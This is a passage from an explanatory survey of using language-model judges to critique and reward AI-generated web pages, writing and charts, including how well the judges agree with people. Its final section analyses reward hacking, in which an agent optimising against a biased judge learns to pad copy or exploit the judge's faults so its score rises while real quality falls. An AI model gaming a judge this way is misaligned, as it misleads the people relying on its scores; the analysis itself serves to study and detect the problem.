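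The criteria also affected the generator directly, because both agents could read them. A phrase about the best designs being "museum quality" pushed the pages towards a similar look. Even the first drafts, which the evaluator hadn't yet seen, were noticeably better than pages from a model without the criteria. Some of the improvement therefore came from the criteria acting as instructions, and the experiment doesn't show how much the critiques added. The shop's owner could get the benefit of the instructions without a judge by giving her agent the criteria.

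Scores rose over the rounds and then levelled off. Later versions were better on the whole, but the engineer regularly preferred one from the middle of a run to the last one. The designs also became more complicated as the generator responded to each critique. So it makes sense for an owner to save every version and look at several at the end.

This is one engineer's account of work with the company's own models. It includes no blind comparison, no controlled study with other people, and no figure for how often the engineer preferred a middle version. It is good evidence that such a loop can run and sometimes produce surprising work, but weak evidence about how much better the loop's pages are.

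How useful the evaluator was also depended on the generator. In the software work, with Claude Opus 4.5, the evaluator caught important faults throughout. Claude Opus 4.6 could do more of the tasks reliably on its own, so the evaluator was unnecessary overhead for those. It still helped with harder work, such as a music-production program, where it found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. It was less useful on musical taste, because Claude couldn't hear the music. The engineer doesn't report whether the stronger model also made the evaluator unnecessary for visual design.

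### What a written critique adds

Lee and colleagues, at Stanford, tested the value of written comments more directly. Their method, Feedback Descent, changes a text (which can be the code for a picture) without retraining any model:

1. The generator receives the best version so far and all the comments from earlier rounds, and writes a new version.
2. A judge compares the new version with the best one, picks the better and explains why.
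3. If the new version wins, it becomes the best version.
4. The comment goes into the history whichever version won, and the loop repeats.

The loop keeps the version the judge chooses and uses the judge's comments to guide what it tries next. A generator that learns only whether it won has to try changes more or less at random, and the number of attempts it needs can grow very quickly with the number of things it could change. A comment such as "make sure the legs are connected to the body" rules out most of those attempts. Lee and colleagues prove an advantage of this kind under idealised assumptions, but note that real comments are approximate and sometimes contradict each other.

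The clearest experiment was on drug-like molecules, which chemists can write as strings of text. A program scored each molecule on how well it should bind to a target protein and how much it resembled a usable drug. The table gives the average over six proteins.

| What the generator received | Average score |
|---|---|
| Choices and written comments | 9.91 |
| Choices only | 8.17 |
| Nothing (the best of many separate attempts) | 8.13 |
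| Comments shuffled between molecules | 7.81 |

For comparison, the best molecules in a database of about 260,000 averaged 9.89. Choices alone were hardly better than no feedback, so nearly all of the gain came from the comments. The wrong comments gave worse results than no comments. A rival method, TextGrad, also used written feedback but based each revision only on the latest molecule, and averaged 7.89 after the same 1,000 steps. This suggests that an agent should keep all the earlier comments on a page, not just the most recent.

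The comments on molecules contained computed facts, such as chemical properties and similarities to known compounds. A critic of the mug shop's page mostly offers opinions, some of them wrong, so its comments may help less. The method tolerated some bad advice. On three of the proteins, shuffling half the comments lowered the average from 10.14 to 9.29, and shuffling all of them lowered it to 7.26. But shuffling only a quarter gave 8.86, worse than shuffling half, so these results are quite noisy.

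The researchers also applied the method to prompts for language models, where it did better than GEPA, a specialised method, on four of eight tests and worse on the other four. Their third application, drawing, is the closest to design. Two OpenAI models wrote code to draw a unicorn, a robot, a mushroom and a city skyline in five styles, including ink wash and stained glass. GPT-5-mini judged the pictures using a separate set of preferences for each style. The comparison pictures came from a generator that had the judge's full rubric but made only one attempt.

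After five rounds, pictures that had started from a plain request won every comparison in 19 of the 20 combinations of subject and style. In a harder test, the loop started from the best pictures made with the rubric alone. Its win rates ranged from 50% to 100%, and it won every comparison in 13 of the 20 combinations. The rubric alone was evidently not enough to meet the judge's standard at the first attempt. But a language model judged every comparison and no people rated the pictures, so the experiment shows only that the loop produced pictures its judge preferred.

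Lee and colleagues also warn that following the feedback step by step may be too restrictive in creative work, which needs exploration as well as refinement. The generator in the museum example could explore because its instructions allowed it to abandon a design.

### A judge in place of a fitness function

Evolutionary search improves a population of candidates by repeatedly scoring them, keeping the best and making altered copies of those. The scoring rule, or fitness function, is normally something a program can compute, such as how fast a piece of code runs. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a language model in *Evolution without an Oracle*.

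Their system, MADE, first splits a vague request into requirements. "Make a good chart" might become "it is a scatter plot" and "it has a title". A judge marks whether a candidate meets each requirement and writes suggestions. The candidate's fitness is the share of requirements it meets. A second model uses the suggestions to revise the better candidates. The researchers kept four candidates and ran three rounds. They used the small model GPT-4.1-nano as the generator in most tasks and the stronger GPT-4o as the judge.

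| Domain | Measure | Comparison | MADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Requirements met, allowing for dependencies between them | 39.9% (GPT-Pilot, the best rival system) | 61.9% |
| Complex written instructions (hard set) | Answers that met every constraint | 72% (single attempt) | 95% |
| Reasoning, planning and similar abilities | Average score from 1 to 5 | 4.28 (single attempt) | 4.90 |
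| Charts | Likeness to a reference chart, from 0 to 100 | 46.2 (single attempt) | 59.9 |

MADE met more of the software requirements, but it completed only one of the 55 tasks, while GPT-Pilot completed three. MADE's first set of candidates had completed two, so the number of completed tasks fell while the share of requirements met rose. A fitness function that counts requirements rewards nearly finished work almost as much as finished work. The shop's rubric has the same weakness, since a page with a broken button can still score well if it passes every other item.

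For reasoning and charts, the system's own judge also supplied the final scores, so a rise from 4.28 to 4.90 may partly reflect that judge's biases. The chart experiment does provide further evidence that written comments help. When the researchers gave the generator only the scores, the final result fell from 59.85 to 54.30, which removed about 40% of the gain over a single attempt. The improvement raised the cost of a chart from 0.6 cents to about 10 cents.

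Two people would rarely disagree about whether a chart has a title, so Zhao and colleagues go too far when they describe this as evolution in a purely subjective setting. The results show that a judge can guide a search when someone can describe the requirements in words, which would cover much of the shop's page, but they don't show that it can guide one towards beauty. The researchers also didn't compare their list of requirements with a single overall score, so it's unclear how much the list helped.

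### Judges as training rewards

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts as rewards in training. Standard reinforcement learning needs each reward to be a number, though, so it loses most of what a judge could write in a critique.

Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, built such a reward from three automatic checks and used it to train two small web-design models, both named AesCoder:

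- The execution check looks for basic errors in the page's code and returns 1 or −1.
- The static check has GPT-5 score a screenshot of the full page out of 100, with 40 points for following the request, 30 for appearance and readability, and 30 for structure.
- The interactive check has GPT-4o plan up to three actions, such as clicking a menu, and try them on the live page. Each action that gets the right response earns one point.

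The total reward is

0.1 × execution + 0.8 × static + 0.1 × interactive

The static check has by far the largest weight. Its instructions tell GPT-5 to use the full range of scores, give average pages average marks and reserve the top fifth of each scale for nearly flawless work. GPT-5 also writes an explanation for each score, but training uses only the total. The researchers limited the interactive check to three actions because agents that operate web pages often fail. If GPT-4o can't operate a menu that works, the page still loses the point.

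To test whether looking at the page helped, the researchers trained another version of each model with a judge that read only the page's code. The smaller model scored 79.0 out of 100 on appearance, structure and following requests with this judge, and 81.9 with the full system. The average number of actions that worked was 0.71 with the code-reading judge and 1.04 with the full system. Because the full system added both screenshots and live interaction, the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

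The final scores came from the same kind of judge as the training rewards, so the human comparisons are more informative. People compared AesCoder's pages with those of other models on 100 requests. AesCoder won over 55% of comparisons with two much larger open models, and close to half of those with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which were among the strongest models at the time. With only 100 requests, a result of 55% could be several points too high or too low. Even so, people liked AesCoder's pages about as much as GPT-5's, which is a substantial result for a model with four billion parameters.

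Xiao and colleagues also asked ten people to compare 200 pairs of pages. Two people agreed with each other 68.7% of the time, while the GPT judge agreed with people 80.9% of the time. The judge's rate may be higher because it tends to pick the page most people prefer. If 81% of people prefer the same page in every pair, two people will agree 0.81² + 0.19² = 69% of the time, and a judge that always picks that page will agree with 81% of people. Model judges can do much worse on other kinds of work.

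### Many small questions, with separate rewards

The similarly named *AesCode* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to write code for slides, posters and dashboards, and replaces the single score with many yes-or-no questions. For each request, an image generator first makes a picture of the page, which may contain misspelt words or wrong numbers but usually has an attractive layout. The model then writes the code with this picture as a guide.

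GPT-5.5 lists the elements in the picture and how they relate to one another, then writes roughly 14 questions from this list. Some are about merits, such as whether the cards line up, and others are about faults, such as whether there are too many cards. Four identical cards get one question about their arrangement instead of four about whether each exists, so repeated elements don't dominate the score. During training, GPT-5.5 answers the questions from the finished page, without seeing the original picture. The reward is the share of answers that match the required ones. This is the weighted rubric formula with equal weights.

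Programs compute six further rewards that don't need a judge. These cover whether the page loads, contains the required text, fits its canvas, has the right data in its tables and charts, places its text sensibly and uses empty space well.

Adding all seven rewards could let an easy check outweigh the visual one. The example below uses invented scores for four drafts on two rewards. Training normalises a set of scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. If a draft's result is positive, training makes similar drafts more likely.

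| Draft | Text check | Visual score | Added, then normalised | Normalised separately, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.82 | 0 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.82 | 0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.6 | +1.15 | +1 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.5 | −1.15 | −1 |

When training adds the scores before normalising them, the text check counts six times as much as the visual score because its scores are more spread out. Draft A looks better than draft D, but training discourages A almost as strongly as D. When training normalises each score separately, the two count equally. The drawback is that trivial differences then count as much as large ones. The last column would be the same if the visual scores were 0.51 and 0.50 instead of 0.6 and 0.5.

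Gao and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured the visual quality of its pages on a scale from 0 to 100:

| Reward design | Visual quality |
|---|---|
| Full system | 75.8 |
| Questions written without first listing the page's elements | 72.6 |
| Rewards added together before normalising | 70.7 |
| One overall score from the visual judge | 68.9 |
| No visual judge | 68.1 |

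A single overall score was barely better than no visual judge, while the checklist questions added nearly eight points. This comparison, which *Evolution without an Oracle* does not make, favours checklists. However, the final measure was also a checklist, with about 36 questions per page, which may give an advantage to models trained on one.

In the human study, 52 participants checked several parts of this system, with three people judging each item. Their majority answers matched the training judge's on 89.3% of sampled questions and the final checklist's on 93.3%. When people compared two pages, their choices agreed with the visual score about 81% of the time. Agreement was 94% when the two pages' scores were far apart, but 67% when they were close. This kind of judge is therefore more reliable at rejecting a poor page than at choosing between two similar revisions.

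People also compared the larger AesCode model, which has 32 billion parameters, to GPT-5.5. AesCode's pages satisfied 86.5% of the content questions, compared with 83.5% for GPT-5.5. On a seven-point scale for appearance, AesCode scored 0.15 points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.34 lower to 0.03 higher. The researchers had decided in advance to treat scores within half a point of each other as equivalent. They report no human comparison between the model trained on questions and the one trained on a single score, so the evidence for a difference between those two models still comes from the automatic checklist.

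AesCode passed 75.4% of the questions about structures that have to work as a whole, such as a timeline with connected steps, while GPT-5.5 passed 87.0%. Gao and colleagues blame the reward for the gap, because one failed question out of about 14 barely changes the total, and the total doesn't show which connection is missing.

Some questions in the final checklist are almost as broad as asking whether the page is good. One asks whether a professional designer taking over the page would leave its colours entirely alone, and others ask the same about its typography and composition. These questions are in the style section, where no model scored above 58%.

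## How closely language-model judges agree with people

Researchers check an LLM judge by asking people the same questions and counting how often the answers match. They do this for questions that no program can settle, such as whether a professional designer would leave a page's colours alone.

### What counts as agreement

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same verdict. It can mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose the mug shop's owner and a judge each accept or reject 100 drafts of her page:

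| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Owner accepts | 75 | 5 |
| Owner rejects | 15 | 5 |

They agree on 80 drafts, which sounds good. But the owner accepts 80% of drafts and the judge 90%. If both had handed out verdicts at those rates without looking at the pages, they would still have agreed 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

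Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74), or about 0.23, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It is low because the judge rejected only 5 of the 20 drafts the owner rejected. If both had accepted half of the drafts, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6. When a judge chooses between two versions, chance agreement is usually 50%, so an accuracy of 73% corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and 54% to 0.08.

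People also disagree with one another, which limits how often any judge can agree with them. The limit depends on whether the judge is compared with one person or with the majority of a panel. Suppose that in every pair of pages, 75% of people prefer the same one, and a judge always picks it. The judge will agree with one person 75% of the time, and with the majority of a three-person panel 84% of the time. In this example, a score of 75% is the best possible if each label comes from one person, but nine points below the limit if it comes from a three-person majority.

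### Creative writing

In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) took pairs of stories that people had written for the same prompt on Reddit, a discussion site where members vote on posts, and counted the story with more upvotes as the better one. Because upvotes depend on more than quality, they kept only pairs in which each story had at least 10 upvotes, the gap in upvotes was at least 25%, and the winner was posted later, so that its lead couldn't come from longer exposure. They also balanced the pairs so that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones.

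On the 2,480 test pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best judge not trained for this task, picking the more popular story 73% of the time. Small open models scored 56–60%. Reward models with eight billion parameters or fewer, trained on 43,827 older pairs, reached 78%. Training a model to write out its reasoning before choosing lowered accuracy to 72%.

Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) found much lower agreement in *Beyond Correctness*. Their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of model-written texts, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, in genres from poetry to advertising copy. An automatic filter removed texts with serious language errors, factual mistakes or clear departures from the request. Trained annotators then scored the rest from 0 to 3 for creative quality, and a pair entered the benchmark only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

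The 14 untrained judges averaged 53.9%, and the seven reward models averaged 58.2%. The reward-model average is slightly uncertain because two of the models have almost identical English results in every genre, which may be an error in the paper. One reward model scored far higher than the rest, at 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. It writes out its reasoning, and Ying and colleagues conclude that reasoning may be necessary for judging taste. One model is weak evidence for this, since two others of the same type scored between 50% and 63%, and reasoning lowered accuracy in LitBench.

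Accuracy also varied by genre. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right on 80.0% of English poetry pairs but 34.8% of English script pairs. Both figures are rough, because the percentages imply only about 25 poetry pairs and 23 script pairs. But 13 of the 14 judges scored below 50% on English scripts, and all 14 scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, a category that includes advertising copy and slogans. The judges averaged about 38% on Chinese promotional writing and about 60% on English promotional writing.

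These judges consistently favoured the texts that the annotators liked less. If they had been guessing, their agreement with the annotators would have fallen on both sides of 50%. For an agent writing copy, this consistent error is a more serious problem than low average agreement. A weak predictor such as AdLlama's reward model can still help if its errors are mostly random, but an agent that follows a consistently mistaken judge will move away from what people want.

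Newer models have not done much better. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on a sample of the same pairs, as part of a larger benchmark, LongJudgeBench. GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6 scored between 52.7% and 59.1%. The highest score, 63.9%, came from Qwen3-32B, a much smaller model. Giving the judges a rubric raised GPT-5.2's score from 52.7% to 57.2% but changed every other score by less than 1.5 points. None of these is among the strongest models available now, so a current model might do better. Still, the results give little reason to expect generally stronger models to have better literary judgement.

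### Why the writing results differ

Part of the gap between 73% and 53.9% arises because the first is LitBench's best score and the second is WritingPreferenceBench's average. LitBench's ten untrained judges averaged about 67%, and the best untrained judge on WritingPreferenceBench reached 68.7% in English.

Differences in the texts and labels probably explain much of the rest. Ying and colleagues think that judges mostly detect errors, and they had removed the worst errors from their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench. LitBench kept amateur stories of uneven quality. However, when Fein and colleagues read 50 of its pairs, they found that the losing stories were more often dry or confusing than ungrammatical. WritingPreferenceBench's labels are also noisier, because only a few annotators judged each pair, while LitBench's labels come from many readers. Fein and colleagues also chose the best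 of several prompts for each family of judges, whereas Ying and colleagues used one prompt for all of them. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

The results for reward models differ because Fein and colleagues trained theirs on votes from the same Reddit forum as the test, while Ying and colleagues tested existing models, including one built to score mathematics. Neither study reports how well a person would do on the same pairs, so it isn't clear how close the best judges come to human performance.

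### Web pages, recommendations and charts

*WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares language-model judges with experts on 654 pairs of model-built web pages, each labelled as a win for one page or a tie. In an early trial, two experts agreed on 65% of pairs. They agreed on 92% when given a checklist written for each request, so the researchers used checklists for the final labels. The best judge, GPT-4.1, matched those labels 70.3% of the time, while people doing the same task matched them 84.6% of the time. With three possible verdicts, chance agreement is about 38%, which gives kappas of roughly 0.53 for GPT-4.1 and 0.75 for people. Ties made the task harder, since a judge that never declared one could score at most 83%.

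We can learn little from these figures about whether a judge can see that a page is ugly, because the judges evidently relied mostly on the code. Adding a screenshot to the code improved their scores by less than three points. GPT-4.1 scored 69.6% with only the code. With only a screenshot, it scored 60.6%, and the other four judges that could read images scored about the same. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because a single screenshot can't show whether a menu works.

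Agreement with people was over eight points higher, on average, when the judge compared two pages directly than when it scored each page separately and the scores were compared. Checklists helped when the judge saw one page at a time, but made little difference when it saw both.

In *Automatic multimodal UX improvement recommendations from LLM agent user simulations*, Chowdhury, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that suggests website improvements. Agents play customers on the websites of real banks and fashion shops, and a model turns the record of each visit into suggestions. Three annotators and an LLM judge decided whether each of 43 suggestions was useful. As the judge, GPT-5.4 at first approved 43% of the suggestions that the annotators considered useless. Adding one sentence that told it to be conservative raised its kappa with the annotators from 0.40 to 0.48. GPT-5.5, tested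 later, reached 0.591, and the annotators' average kappa with one another was 0.724.

The researchers treat 0.724 as the ceiling, which puts GPT-5.5 at 82% of human agreement. But the annotators reached that level only after debating their differences. Their initial independent ratings had a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for three or more raters) of 0.38. GPT-5.5 may therefore be about as good as one annotator working alone, although it had the easier task of matching a majority. With only 43 suggestions, a kappa near 0.5 has a margin of error of roughly 0.25, so the improvement from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could be due to chance. The annotators were doctoral students with experience in engineering teams, not practising designers.

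A judge can also agree with the majority without reflecting how much people disagree. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) asked ten people to compare 24 pairs of charts and choose one or call them equal. Five models judged each pair ten times, with some randomness in their answers. The researchers measured the spread of answers with entropy, which is 0 when all ten answers match and about 0.88 bits when they split 7 to 3.

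Four of the five models were more certain than the panel on 21 to 24 of the 24 pairs. A predictor that knew how people would divide would have been more certain than the panel on only about 11. The typical difference was about 0.9 bits, which is the gap between people splitting 7 to 3 and a model giving the same answer ten times. The fifth model, Phi-4 Multimodal, came closer to the panel's spread of answers, but it misidentified a chart type or failed to name one in 57% of its answers, so the variation probably came from misreading the charts.

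A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would also look overconfident on this measure, so certainty alone isn't an error. But some of the certain verdicts were wrong. Nine of the ten people preferred a stacked area chart of video game sales, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose a heatmap in every run. The heatmap showed the answer more precisely, but Bakshi and colleagues think people found it tiring to read. If the shop's owner asks a judge about her page ten times and gets the same answer each time, she still doesn't know whether her visitors would agree with one another.

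The table gathers the main results. The tasks and measures differ too much for the rows to form a ranking.

| Study | Task | Judge | Year | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fein and colleagues | Stories by people | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge | 2025 | 73% | Not reported |
| | | Trained reward models | 2025 | 78% | Not reported |
| Ying and colleagues | Model-written texts in eight genres | 14 untrained judges, average | 2026 | 53.9% | Not reported |
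| | | Seven reward models, average | 2026 | 58.2% | Not reported |
| Chen and colleagues | A sample of the same texts | Five newer models | 2026 | 52.7–59.1% | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | Web pages, with ties | GPT-4.1, the best judge | 2025 | 70.3% | 84.6% |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Usefulness of suggestions | GPT-5.4 | 2026 | κ = 0.48 | κ = 0.724 after debate |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 2026 | κ = 0.591 | κ = 0.724 after debate |
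| Bakshi and colleagues | Charts | Four of five models | 2026 | More certain than people on 21–24 of 24 pairs | About 11 expected from a calibrated predictor |

### Order, length and model-written text

Judges also make systematic errors, which averaging over more pages won't remove. Many change their verdict when the two versions swap places. On the creative writing pairs in LongJudgeBench, Kimi-K2.6 did this in 10.6% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 46.0%, DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 62.0% and GPT-4o-mini in 78.7%.

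A judge that gives the same verdict in both orders isn't necessarily accurate. Chen and colleagues averaged each judge's accuracy over the two orders, so a pair with contradictory verdicts counts as half right. Such pairs contribute 31 points of DeepSeek's 58.4% accuracy. The other 27 points come from the 38% of pairs on which it gave the same verdict twice, so it was right on about 72% of those. The same calculation gives only about 57% for Kimi. (Both figures assume no ties or failed answers.) Asking in both orders and discarding contradictions would make DeepSeek much more accurate, but would leave it without a verdict on most pairs. It would hardly improve Kimi's accuracy.

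In WebDevJudge, GPT-4.1 contradicted itself on about one pair in six when the order of the pages was swapped, nearly always by favouring the page shown second. This happened even though Li and colleagues had told the judges to ignore the order. An agent loop that always showed the new version second would therefore accept some revisions only because of their position. Ties were no more common than wins or losses among the contradictory pairs, so the problem did not arise mainly when the pages were equally good.

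Length can mislead a judge too. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, the longer story won 65% of the pairs. A reward model trained on unbalanced pairs learned to score the longer story higher in most cases, and its accuracy levelled off at 70%. An agent that optimised its copy for this model's score would learn to pad it.

A long answer can also look thorough without being useful. In one LongJudgeBench case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. The answer was about 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max scored it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

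The third error is a preference for text that a model wrote. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, people and a judge rated 100 stories by people and 100 by models without knowing who had written them. The people rated the models' stories significantly higher on only two of eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration, while the judge rated them significantly higher on all eleven. For novelty, the judge's gap between the two sets was 0.70 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.15 for the people.

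For overall creativity, however, the judge's gap was 0.10 points and the people's was 0.11. The judge's gap was statistically significant only because the judge gave nearly every story a 5, so its scores hardly varied. This failure to tell stories apart may matter more to an agent than the judge's bias. Even among the stories by people, the rank correlation between the judge's scores and human scores was 0.23 for creativity and 0.01 for surprise. The judge's creativity scores tracked its elaboration scores most closely, whereas people's tracked novelty, originality and surprise more closely. An agent rewriting the mug shop's copy for this judge might score well just by adding detail.

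### When the answer depends on the judge

In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) compared written critiques of photographs, which are much like the comments an agent might receive on a page. For each of 100 photographs from a Reddit critique forum, they paired one person's critique with a critique from each of six models, making 600 pairs. Four judges chose the more useful critique in each pair. Claude Opus 5 preferred the model's critique 51.3% of the time, and GPT-4o 88.7%.

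The judges differed most over critiques from the two smallest models. GPT-4o rated these above the human critiques in 73–81% of pairs, but Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in only 9–12%. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which come from different companies, agreed on 85.8% of all pairs, while GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5 agreed on 52.4%. For the two strongest critics, Kimi-K2.6 and GPT-5.5, all four judges rated the model's critiques above the human ones in at least 84% of pairs. An owner could therefore use any of these judges to tell a strong critic from a weak one, but whether a weak critic seemed better than a person would depend on the judge.

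Length explains part of the preference. The models wrote two to three times as much as the people, whose critiques averaged 54 words. When the researchers asked the models for 30–60 words, GPT-4o's preference for the models' critiques fell from 88.7% to 71.0%, and Claude Opus 5's from 51.3% to 41.5%. The shorter critiques may also have left out useful advice, so the drop doesn't prove that the judges were biased. The human annotators rated only how similar the critiques were, not how useful, so the study can't show which judge was right.

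Models and people criticised the photographs differently. People mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques and most other aspects less often, while the models mentioned composition in over 97% and covered nearly everything else as well. Some of what the models wrote was also generic. Critiques by models that saw only the photographer's title and description were almost as similar to the human critiques as those by models that saw the photograph, although seeing it made more difference to the strongest models. If a critic comments on everything, the shop's agent can't tell which fault to fix first, and it may use a round changing the typeface when the photograph is the main problem.

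### The average person or a particular one

Most of these studies compare a judge's verdicts with those of one particular group of people. Fein and colleagues note that Reddit's users are reported to be disproportionately male and educated. WritingPreferenceBench had four English annotators. A judge that does well on LitBench can predict what Reddit readers like, but it may be much worse at predicting what people who buy handmade mugs like.

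For questions of personal taste, the owner needs a judge that predicts her own choices. The designers in *DesignPref* disagreed about as often as people would if they split 75 to 25 on every pair of designs. With that split, a judge that always predicted the group's favourite would be wrong about an individual's choice a quarter of the time. A personalised judge could do better, but the person's own consistency would limit its accuracy. If the owner would make the same choice again in 85% of pairs, the best possible predictor would be right about 92% of the time.

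Existing personalised judges fall far short of that limit. The models trained on single designers' votes in *DesignPref* were right about 60% of the time. Even a perfect judge of average taste would have reached about 75%, so their larger problem was how little they had learned about taste in general. They also needed hundreds of votes from each designer. A few scored examples, like those Anthropic's engineer gave the evaluator, take less work to produce, but the engineer reported no figure for how much they helped.

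An owner can also tell a model to judge the page as a particular kind of customer would. Chowdhury and colleagues gave their simulated customers five personas, such as a young professional looking for cotton trousers in a sale. They assessed how useful the resulting suggestions were, not how closely each persona resembled real customers. A persona may therefore work well for finding problems without reliably predicting what young professionals prefer.

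A judge that matched the owner's taste perfectly could still approve a page that confuses her customers. It would suit decisions about colours and tone, but a judge tested against likely buyers would be more useful for checking whether the page is clear.

### Work unlike the test examples

Researchers measure agreement on a fixed set of examples, but an agent keeps producing new work. Fein and colleagues therefore also tested their judges on newly generated stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the trained reward model's highest- and lowest-scoring stories from each set were paired. When 10 to 13 people compared each pair, they chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been right on 73% of the Reddit pairs but did no better than chance on the new stories.

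Fein and colleagues take this as evidence that their reward model also works on new stories. It did better than chance, but 57% is a weak result for a model that scored 78% on the benchmark, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since one reader's preference is harder to predict than the upvotes of many. The stories may also have been more alike than those on Reddit, because two related models wrote them all. An agent's drafts of a single page would probably be even more alike.

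A benchmark can also miss an error that is rare in its examples but common in an agent's work. Suppose a judge picks the page that people prefer in 80% of ordinary pairs, but always favours a page with a row of award badges, which customers distrust, over the page without badges that people always prefer. If such badges appear in one benchmark pair in a hundred, the judge scores 79.2%, and probably nobody will notice the fault. If an agent then learns to add badges, and half of its comparisons involve them, the judge will be right in only 40% of those comparisons overall.

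## What happens when an agent optimises against an imperfect judge

A judge that overrates award badges does little harm until an agent starts adding badges to every page. The harm from any fault in a judge depends on how strongly the agent optimises for a higher score and whether doing so leads it to exploit that fault.

### The parts of a score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

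score = true quality + bias + random error

True quality is how well the page does what the owner wants, which nobody can observe directly. Bias is the part of the judge's error that depends on the page's features, so it recurs on other pages with the same features. Random error changes from one call to the next for reasons unrelated to the page. If a page's true quality is 6, bias towards long copy adds 1 point and random error adds 0.5 on that call, the score is 7.5.

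Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a judge who adds the same amount to every draft's score still ranks the drafts correctly. Only errors that favour some drafts over others can change which one the agent chooses. A constant error could still make an agent stop too early if it stops at a pass mark.

### Why the winning draft disappoints

Even random error makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose the agent writes 16 drafts of the mug shop's page. Their true quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge has no bias, but its random error follows the same curve. The variances add up to 2, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41.

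The highest of 16 draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 on average. But only half of the variance in the scores comes from quality, so only half of the winner's lead is real:

winner's true quality = winning score × (variance of quality) / (variance of quality + variance of error)

This gives 2.50 × 1/2 = 1.25. The other 1.25 of the 2.50 is luck. The judge was still useful, because a draft picked at random would be worth 0 on average. A perfect judge would have found one worth 1.77.

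| Drafts | Winner's average score | Winner's average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 |

As the agent writes more drafts, the winning score becomes more inflated, but the winning page keeps getting better. Scoring each draft more than once also helps. If the judge scores each of the 16 drafts four times and the agent uses the averages, the error variance falls to a quarter and the winner is worth 1.58. With 16 scores per draft, it is worth 1.71.

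### A fixed liking for long drafts

Suppose the judge has a bias instead of random error. It adds one point for every standard deviation by which a draft is longer than average, and length has nothing to do with quality. The arithmetic for the first round is the same as before, so the winner scores 2.50 and is worth 1.25. It is also 1.25 standard deviations longer than average. Having the judge score each draft 16 times and averaging the results doesn't help, because it gives the draft the same score every time. A second judge would help only if it didn't share the bias.

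Bias also builds up over several rounds. When the agent writes 16 variations on the winner, the judge makes new random errors in scoring them, but the variations inherit the winner's length. The bias also has more influence in later rounds. Early drafts differ a lot in quality because there is a lot to fix. Once the page is good, most revisions hardly change its quality but can still make the copy longer.

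Suppose customers dislike padding, so each unit of length takes 0.1 points off the page's true quality while adding one point to its score. In the first round, the winner gains 1.25 points for better content and loses about 0.12 for length, so the page improves by 1.12. In a later round, the content of the drafts varies by only 0.2 points, while their length varies as much as before. The winner now gains 0.07 points for content and loses 0.17 for length, so the page gets 0.10 points worse even though its score rises by 1.80.

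This rise and fall is the classic pattern of over-optimisation. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, traces it to 2023 research on reward models by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, and reports their finding that true quality peaks and then falls when a developer optimises hard enough against a learned score. But Wahi cites later work in which quality could also rise steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

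### How an agent reaches the fault

Selecting among drafts can exploit a fault in the judge only if the generator already produces drafts with the feature the judge wrongly rewards. If one draft in a hundred has that feature, a batch of 16 contains at least one such draft 15% of the time, and a batch of 64 does 47% of the time. Training can make the feature appear in nearly every draft.

Standing instructions can have a similar effect without any training, because an agent applies them to every later page. Wahi reports that revising a prompt in a production system raised the share of explanations that passed the judge from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects stayed the same. If the shop's agent keeps notes on what scores well, the owner can read them, unlike a model's weights, but a line that looks harmless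 may still change the pages a great deal.

### The essay-editing experiment

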